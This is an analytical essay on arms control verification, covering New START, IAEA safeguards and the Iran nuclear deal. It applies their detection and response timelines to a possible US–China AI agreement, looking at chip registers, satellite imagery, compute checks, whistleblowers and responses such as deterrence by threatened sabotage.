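Since the 1980s, US officials have applied a similar condition, called "effective verification", to arms control treaties. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on the 2010 New START treaty with Russia, quotes the diplomat Paul Nitze's explanation of the term. Nitze wanted the United States to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Krass reached a similar conclusion in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, after reviewing almost 40 years of arms control.

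Restricting the standard to significant violations makes it easier to meet, because large violations are easier to find. Under New START, US inspectors could check the number of warheads on up to ten Russian missiles a year. If one missile in 20 carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If one in five did, the chance would be 89 percent.

Russia also had little to gain by cheating on New START. The US defense secretary told the Senate that extra Russian warheads would hardly affect America's ability to strike back, because American submarines at sea would survive an attack, and that the United States could quickly load more warheads of its own. In the terms used here, W was small and the effect delay was short. The Soviet Union's violation of the ban on biological weapons was a harder case because, according to the Senate report, the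 United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification.

### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb components. An earlier edition also gives the IAEA's goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion. These goals apply in states where the agency has been unable to rule out undeclared nuclear activity.

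| Diverted material | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to IAEA guidance included in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. But a match leaves no time to respond, and for metal the detection goal is at least three times the conversion time. However, the conversion times assume that the violator has already built and tested its conversion plants and the other parts of the bomb, and they exclude transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would take longer, giving others more time to react.

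The goals still suggest that inspections alone cannot give enough warning about a large stock of weapons-grade metal. The alternative is to keep states from holding such stocks.

### Buying time in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers lengthened Iran's breakout time by limiting both stocks and equipment. In USIP's *Kerry Explains the Deal at CFR*, US Secretary of State John Kerry defines breakout time as the time Iran would need to obtain enough material for one bomb, not counting the time to build it. An overview from the Office of Senator Manchin put the pre-deal breakout time at two to three months. US negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

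Iran had 12,000 kg of enriched uranium and 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that raise the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The deal let it keep 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but almost three-quarters of the work needed to reach that level is already done at 3.67 percent.

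The table gives rough breakout times, calculated with the standard formula for enrichment work. The calculation is based on the assumptions that about 10,000 of the old centrifuges were running before the deal, that each produces 0.85 separative work units a year, and that one bomb takes the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235.

| Centrifuges running | Large stock of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg stock |
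|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 4 months | 12 months |

The limit on centrifuges doubles the breakout time and the limit on the stock triples it, so neither limit alone would have extended it to a year. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* also attributes the one-year figure to the two limits together.

Critics disputed whether a year was long enough. Kerry expected it to leave time for sanctions, then ultimatums and, if those failed, military force. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* argues that several US agencies would have to examine any evidence of a breach before the president saw a case for action, which could take months. Under the deal, Iran could also delay access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days, according to an explainer by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. If inspectors took a month to become suspicious, Iran used all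 24 days and the agencies took four months, about six months would remain for a response. One speaker in the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-677* thought sanctions would take too long to rebuild, probably leaving force as the only option.

JINSA (2022), a Washington group critical of the Iran nuclear deal, warned that a breakout time below two months could leave too little time to detect a breach and respond effectively. It also criticised the deal for letting Iran store its surplus centrifuges rather than requiring it to destroy them or ship them out. A limit on the number of centrifuges in operation gives less protection if Iran can put the stored ones back into service.

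The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran then broke the deal's limits one after another at 60-day intervals, starting in May 2019. It exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile, enriched uranium to a higher level, started using better centrifuges and resumed enrichment at an underground site. None of these steps produced a bomb, but the Center put the breakout time at a week or less by November 2024. A 24-day dispute over access would then have lasted more than three times as long as the breakout.

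Limits on capacity also restrict peaceful uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as a general dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology.

### Iran after the strikes

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Nuclear facilities were also hit in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

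The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location. The uranium was enriched to up to 60 percent, which leaves about 1 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent. By the IAEA's 25-kilogram measure, it would be enough for about ten bombs.

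Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026) and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). In September, for the first time in 20 years, the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an older investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

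The strikes reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but the loss of access that followed made a new breach harder to detect. Without knowing what Iran still has, the IAEA cannot say how long a breakout would take or whether it could warn of one in time.

### Small steps

Dividing large bargains into small steps, as Axelrod advised, also limits what a single defection can win. The economist Thomas Schelling had already given an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. If one pays the full sum first, the other may be tempted to keep their own money. If they take turns making small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment.

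Suppose that A and B each agree to close ten facilities. Each closure lowers the owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other party's by 3. If they close all ten at once, a party that secretly keeps its facilities open gains 10 and has no later exchange to lose. If they each close one at a time and check before continuing, a party that cheats gains 1 but loses the net gain of 2 from each remaining step. The parties still need some other reason to complete the last step, or cooperation will unravel by backward induction. However, that reason needs to be worth only 1 instead of 10.

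Faster detection makes this method more practical. Ten steps take five years if each check takes six months, but ten months if each check takes one month.

Disarmament steps of equal size can carry different risks. Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating shifts the balance of power more under a ban. Hiding ten weapons would matter little while both sides had hundreds, but it could be decisive if the other side had just destroyed its last one. The final steps may therefore need much better monitoring than the first.

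The order of the steps can also cause disagreement. In 1946, the United States proposed eliminating nuclear weapons under an international authority whose controls would take effect in stages. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the first important argument between the United States and the Soviet Union was about how the controls would relate to eliminating the weapons, not about how much inspection was necessary. Small steps can also help a violator. Iran eroded the nuclear deal in 60-day steps, none of which gave it a bomb.

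### Monitoring that reveals too much

Better monitoring usually requires more access, and access can expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that this often prevents arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another monitors it. If the monitor relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when, leaving out discounting,

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

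Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects the work if it does not succeed. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, G is what the violator gains by succeeding instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 0.5, the monitor must detect at least 28 percent of unsuccessful attempts if λ is 0.1. If the violator works twice as fast, raising λ to 0.2, the monitor must detect at least 69 percent.

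When the monitor's own intelligence isn't enough to detect cheating, the other state has to let inspectors in. Inspections may show the monitor where to attack or how to gain an advantage in an arms race. If the access needed to reveal cheating would also tempt the monitor to exploit what it learned, no level of access is acceptable to both states.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if access exposed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the need to respond before breakout, but with perfect monitoring, the monitor would learn of a breach at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. The violator would therefore gain nothing extra by signing and then cheating. This assumes that the deal does not slow the monitor's response. A developer that disbanded its own team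 under an agreement could be worse off than if it had never signed, even if it detected the breach on the first day.

Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

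Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted inspections, but they cannot show that American leaders would have accepted a clean result. Iraq's arms dispute and the two other rivalries in the study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for variety rather than at random, so the figure indicates how much was at stake in these cases but not how often the problem prevents agreements.

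States have reduced the problem in several ways, such as limiting weapons they can monitor from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production quickly. Satellites later made some US–Soviet limits possible without inspections.

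Another approach is to design inspections that reveal only whether a party is complying. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring at one Soviet missile plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without exposing the design of the others. New START let each side cover its warheads while inspectors counted them, but inspectors could first examine and measure the covers.

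A third party could also inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq made that trust harder to establish.

Negotiators can also choose which stage of a weapons programme to monitor. Producing bomb material is usually slow and done in a few large plants, while turning that material into a weapon is quicker and easier to hide on a military base. The Iran deal provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think Iran might have rejected access to those bases because such access could have helped the United States choose targets. Monitoring the slower stage gave other states more time to respond and exposed fewer of Iran's military secrets.

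## How quickly breaches of an AI agreement could be detected

The IAEA can base its deadlines on how long it takes to make a bomb. Nobody has comparable experience with AI, and the United States and China are still in early talks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The government statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views and a channel for AI incidents, but do not mention limits or verification. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

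Estimates of detection times therefore have to come from proposals. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. It expected detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then, which is a bad sign for the November commitment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 ways of checking compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with specific deadlines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they call their numbers best guesses. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence.

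### What a breach would look like

An agreement could limit several things, and each kind of breach would leave different traces.

| What the agreement limits | Example of a breach | Main traces |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | A developer trains a model with more computation than the agreement allows | Weeks of heavy use of many linked chips |
| Computing capacity | A state leaves a data centre off the register | Missing chips, power lines, cooling equipment |
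| Automated AI research | A developer lets models design their successors with little human direction | Records of what the models did, staff who know |
| Deployment | A company puts a model into wide use without a required safety test | A public product, or internal records if the company uses the model only itself |

The draft treaty measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires inspectors to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

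The draft also requires states to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few private individuals own that many.

An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), focused on unauthorised data centres and training runs. Automated research is harder to detect than either, because a company uses its chips in much the same way whether a model is doing forbidden research or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because, as of August 2025, they did not think models were capable enough for it to matter much. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one suggests that the gap matters now.

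### Finding undeclared computers

Detection would start with a register of chips. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to list its chip clusters, with their locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. New chips are fairly easy to count because one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors.

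Older chips are the main source of error when comparing the shared register with sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so a mismatch could be due to a secret data centre, an old smuggling deal or a clerical mistake. A register reveals where a country's computing power is, but Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than the models themselves, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Sales records already exist, but states would have to set up the register.

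The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of training. It also shows when Scher and colleagues expect states to have registered the clusters, and how useful they think satellite and aerial images would be to foreign inspectors.

| Size of cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach the banned level | Registered by | Satellite and aerial images |
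|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | not useful |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | not useful |

For all but the very largest clusters, registration takes about as long as a forbidden training run. That leaves no time to respond, as with the IAEA's detection goals. The delay matters less than it would for a bomb, because Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous. The table is also less demanding than the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register even the smallest clusters.

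Satellite images and power use can reveal large data centres without anyone's permission. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips, and that locating large data centres would take days or weeks. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

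Satellite images are available today and expose little that a rival could not already see. They show that a site exists but not what its chips are computing. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends using them alongside other methods. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement, because a determined state might be able to conceal a site.

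False alarms could be a serious problem, since aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power to data centres. Suppose analysts review 1,000 industrial sites every quarter, one of which is a hidden data centre. If they have a 90 percent chance of recognising it and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others, they will flag about 11 sites, and each flagged site has only an 8 percent chance of being the real one. They would raise about 40 false alarms a year, twice the 20 challenge inspections the draft treaty allows in any one country.

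An inspection can usually settle the matter quickly, because server racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable inside the building. The draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, compared with the 24 days Iran could take. But the 24 hours begin only when the treaty's Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, so the delay has no upper limit. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

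States have long experience of inspecting weapons sites and could start inspecting data centres without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. But physical access also exposes more than those tools would, because an inspector who walks through a data centre may learn about its security or its military customers. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in Iraq.

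### Checking what declared computers do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to know what the chips are being used for. For declared training, the draft treaty would require inspectors from both the United States and China to approve any run above 10^22 operations in writing before it begins, so an oversized run that its developer declared would never start.

To catch false declarations, inspectors could repeat some of the work. An operator would record what its chips had done, and the inspectors would pick random pieces, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that operators commit to their records before they know which parts the inspectors will choose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues,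 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre to compute a digital fingerprint of all the data that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint, which would expose any change to the records.

How soon such checks detect a breach depends on how much of the record is false. Suppose inspectors repeat ten random pieces of work a day and always recognise a false one. If 1 percent of the pieces are false, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding one within 30 days. If only 0.1 percent are false, they need about 300 days for the same chance. Honest results can differ slightly when a computer repeats the work, so inspectors would have to allow some variation. A tighter allowance would produce more false alarms.

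The records would contain a company's most valuable secrets, including its models and training data. Baker and colleagues therefore want the checks to run inside secure computers that release little more than the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a form of this technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the versions available in 2025, so the method is not ready to settle a dispute between rival states.

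Devices attached to chips, or features built into them, could provide evidence almost continuously. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. They would give the most detail, but states would have to trust the manufacturer, and many existing chips might need replacing. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
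- Network taps could copy a sample of the data that passes between chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest ones would require new networking hardware.
- Sensors could measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals and show whether the chips had done more work than their operator declared.

Sensors leave a margin of error. If inspectors could account for a site's computing only to within 5 percent, they would not know what 5,000 chips out of 100,000 were doing. All these devices could also be used for spying, so both sides would have to examine their design and manufacture. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against attack, so nobody yet knows how often they would raise false alarms or miss a breach. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip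 features that could withstand a hostile state.

### What people could reveal

A large AI project needs many people, any of whom might reveal a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists leave out people such as construction workers and suppliers, who might also notice a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues consider staff reports, interviews and intelligence work the quickest methods to put in place because they need no new technology.

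Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The first report would come after an average of four months with 287 people, and two years with 50. If a response takes three months, deterring the earlier developers at r = 1 requires a detection rate of at least 1.06 a year, or about 106 people at that 1 percent chance. The real chance could be much lower in a state that chose its staff for loyalty and watched them closely, or higher if many of the staff feared what they were building.

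The draft treaty tries to encourage people to report breaches by offering them asylum and banning retaliation. Staff who are interviewed could reveal trade secrets as well as breaches, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to an agreed set of questions. Reports can also be malicious or mistaken. For example, an engineer may report an unusually large run without knowing that inspectors approved it.

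Automation weakens this source of evidence because fewer people know what a company is training if AI agents do the engineers' work. Baker and colleagues think some people would still have to run the organisation and maintain its data centres. But automated research needs fewer people than any other breach, and it is also one of the hardest to detect from a data centre's records.

### Detection delays and the gain from a breach

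While others keep to an agreement, a violator can gain up to the progress it would have made in an open race. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single scale of AI capability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 points a month. The last column of the table converts each delay into points at that rate.

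| Evidence | Breach | Detection delay | Basis | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Oversized run that the developer declares | none | sourced: draft treaty | none |
| Chip register | Chips missing from the next update | up to 90 days | sourced: draft treaty | up to 3.5 points |
| Satellite images and power use | Locating a large data centre | days or weeks | sourced: Scher and colleagues | about 1 point or less |
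| Challenge inspection | Banned activity at a suspected site | 1 day after approval | sourced: draft treaty | under 0.1 points |
| Images followed by an inspection | Hidden site with over 10,000 chips | 2 months | estimate | 2.3 points |
| Repeating declared work | 1 percent of records false | 1 month | estimate | 1.2 points |
| Repeating declared work | 0.1 percent of records false | 10 months | estimate | 11.5 points |
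| Devices on or near chips | Undeclared training at a monitored site | days, once the devices exist | estimate | under 0.5 points |
| Staff reports | Project with 287 people | 4 months on average | estimate | 5 points |
| Staff reports | Project with 50 people | 2 years on average | estimate | 28 points |

The two-month estimate for a hidden site allows one month for analysts to find it and one for the council to approve an inspection. The figures taken from sources are proposed deadlines and expert judgements, because no state has tested them against a determined violator. If analysts miss a site or a register is forged, the breach could go undetected for much longer.

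The points also do not measure how valuable a lead is. A covert project would usually have fewer chips than an open one and progress more slowly. But a breach that let models speed up AI research could produce faster gains than the past trend.

The gap between American and Chinese AI helps show how much a violator could gain before being detected. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. If the gap is six months, a violator that went undetected for two months could advance by about a third of that distance. If it went undetected for six, a Chinese violator might catch up and an American one might double its lead.

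Most of the delays in the table are well within the 11 months that the two developers could tolerate at r = 1, and shorter than the nine months left for detection when a decisive lead takes a year and a response takes three months. The exceptions are small projects and small discrepancies, which might bring smaller gains. How much these exceptions matter depends on how much a violator can do with limited computing power.

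### Hidden chips and faster progress

Suppose a violator wanted to carry out a training run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of C operations on N hidden chips takes

C/(10^15 × N) seconds.

C falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 operations today.

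| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | With today's methods | After one more year of progress | After three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 months | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 13 months | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 11 years | 14 months |

With a tenth as many hidden chips, the run takes ten times as long. Inspectors who can rule out any hidden stock above 10,000 chips would therefore have about three years to detect such a project, compared with four months if they can rule out only stocks above 100,000. A good register can help more than quicker inspection because it gives others more time even when it does not reveal the breach.

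This calculation is still uncertain. If a tenth of the smuggled chips ended up in one secret project, it would have between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and the run would take between four months and three years. The project would also need time for experiments and building its data centres, so these times are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

States could gain far more time by giving up AI chips altogether. Scher and colleagues say a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. They decided against this because it would also end the use of existing AI systems, and they think monitoring could provide enough warning. Their draft still allows limits on the number of new chips, to stop a state from building up capacity and then leaving the agreement.

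As training methods improve, chip limits provide less warning time. To keep it constant, inspectors would each year have to find clusters a third the size of those they had to find the year before. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would shorten the three-year run on 10,000 chips to about five months, possibly with little warning. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as training, although a discovery is much easier to hide than a data centre.

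Faster progress also makes a breach more tempting. If the pace doubles, the two developers' defection gain g might also double, from 2 to 4. With π still at 3 and r at 1, the longest tolerable delay falls from 11 months to under 7. If the race is also likely to end twice as soon, r rises to 2 and the limit falls to just over 3 months.

The effect is even larger when one breach can win outright. A decisive lead that used to take 12 months would take 6 at twice the pace. Deciding and acting would not automatically get faster. If they still took three months, the time left for detection would fall from nine months to three, and a 90-day register would use up all of it.

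### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point out that it is much harder to show that no secret project exists than to check a declared one. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are missing from the register. A violator can choose the breach that is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a breach with each of the first three checks but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a violator would probably hide a data centre, and the overall chance of detection would be close to 40 percent.

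Supporters reply that several methods can cover the same weakness. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that individually imperfect checks can still deter a state from cheating in secret, because it has to avoid detection every time. If five independent sources of evidence each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a project within a year, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent. That would be enough to deter many breaches, but it falls short of the 91 percent needed when a lasting lead is worth ten times as much as the agreement, even if the response were immediate. The sources may not be independent either, since a state that can silence its engineers can probably also falsify its register.

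A suspicious power reading, a gap in sales records and an anonymous report might each have an innocent explanation, but waiting to combine them adds to the delay in detecting a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. This would work best where the investigation can finish before the violator gains much.

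Harack and colleagues concluded that verification could work even under deliberately difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that training methods might improve rapidly, and that an agreement might have to cover the AI systems of armies and intelligence agencies. Their plan depends on new monitoring hardware in data centres and on a separate data centre that both sides have checked, so states would need time to build the system before they could use it.

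The five years that Baker and colleagues allow may be the most serious difficulty. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 240 in five years. A task that takes 10,000 chips today would then take about 40, far too few for satellites to find. They accept that no agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest and most powerful systems, which would still need large numbers of chips, while societies prepare defences against the capabilities that will later spread.

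## How parties to an AI agreement could respond in time

Detecting a breach does nothing to stop it unless somebody responds. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. He warned that a state would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. He had set out the possible reactions in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a 1960 memorandum for the research organisation RAND.

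*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé expected world opinion to forget violations quickly and injured states to drop sanctions that got in the way of their other goals. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which put the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further. He thought restoration alone was a weak threat, because a violator gains if it isn't caught and ends up no worse off if it is.

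If developer B responds to a breach by restarting its own project, the measure is restorative, but developer A still loses the value of cooperation. At r = 1, that loss is enough to deter A for delays of up to 11 months. If the agreement is worth only 0.5 a year to A instead of 3, the limit falls to less than 3 months. Iklé's objection therefore applies most to parties that gain little from the agreement.

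Punitive measures deter more but also burden the punisher more. Iklé wrote that states would have to show they were ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Forty years later, Roberts found that states had many more sanctions and compliance bodies to draw on, but that there were few cases in which they had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

### From suspicion to response

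Suppose country A has secretly built a large data centre. A month after the breach begins, analysts in country B notice a building that uses far more power than its declared purpose requires. The table gives illustrative times for what happens next, depending on whether the parties have prepared.

| Step | Prepared | Unprepared | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the images with power and chip sales records | 1 week | 1 month | Different agencies hold the records |
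| Ask A for an explanation | 1 week | 1 month | A gives partial answers |
| Approve and carry out an inspection | 1 week | 2 months | A disputes access |
| Agree that the findings show a breach | 1 week | 3 months | B's partners doubt the evidence |
| Choose a response | 1 week | 2 months | Leaders have not discussed the options |
| Make the response cost A something | 1 week | 3 months | B has to rebuild its own project |

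Including the first month, the prepared parties respond after about two and a half months and the unprepared ones after 13. If A needs a year to gain a lasting lead, 13 months is too late, even though B had its first evidence 11 months before the deadline.

Disputes over evidence can last a long time because B's partners may prefer not to act. Roberts says that many US allies came to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union was using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, but he adds that some must have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to agree to punitive measures. States also have little reason to help when a violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments in Iraq's.

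B can save time by doing some of these steps in parallel. If it starts rebuilding its project when it demands the inspection, the three months of rebuilding overlap with the disputes over access and evidence. The total for an unprepared B then falls from 13 months to 10, which is within the deadline. If the suspicion is wrong, B has wasted some money but has not broken the agreement, provided the agreement allows this early rebuilding.

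### What each response costs

The responses available to B differ in more than speed. The table gives rough judgements of how they compare.

| Response | Time until it affects A | Cost to B | Can B undo it? | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an inspection | Days, if A cannot block it | Small, but A may demand the same access | Yes, except for any secrets revealed | Small |
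| Collect a financial penalty | Days if an outsider holds a deposit, years if A contests it in court | Small, apart from B's own deposit | Yes, by repaying it with interest | Small to moderate |
| Suspend chip supplies | Months, unless A is already short of chips | Lost sales | Mostly, but A may find other suppliers | Moderate |
| Resume its own development | Weeks to months | The risks that the agreement was meant to avoid | Only partly, because B keeps what it learns | Large |
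| Sabotage or attack A's project | Hours to weeks, once prepared | Retaliation, possibly war | No | Very large |

Suspending chip supplies works best early, before a violator has hidden enough chips to finish its project without another delivery.

B can restart the forbidden project without anyone else's consent, but it may not want to. Roberts gives a parallel from biological weapons. The United States had given up its arsenal and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russia's breaking the ban. A developer that joined an agreement because it thought the project might end in disaster would be in the same position. Its threat to resume would be hard to believe, so it would need another way to penalize a breach.

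A deposit avoids this problem. An outsider can hand over the money without B having to do anything dangerous, and can return it if new evidence clears A. Deposits suit companies better than states, though, because a deposit has to be large enough to matter and governments are unlikely to let an outsider hold that much of their money.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to reach for the most dangerous option in the table if a rival comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the prospect of sabotage could deter states from racing, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The argument has four premises:

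- A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others.
- Its rivals would see the project coming.
- They could disrupt it, beginning with covert sabotage and going as far as missile strikes on data centres.
- They would rather risk a conflict than accept domination.

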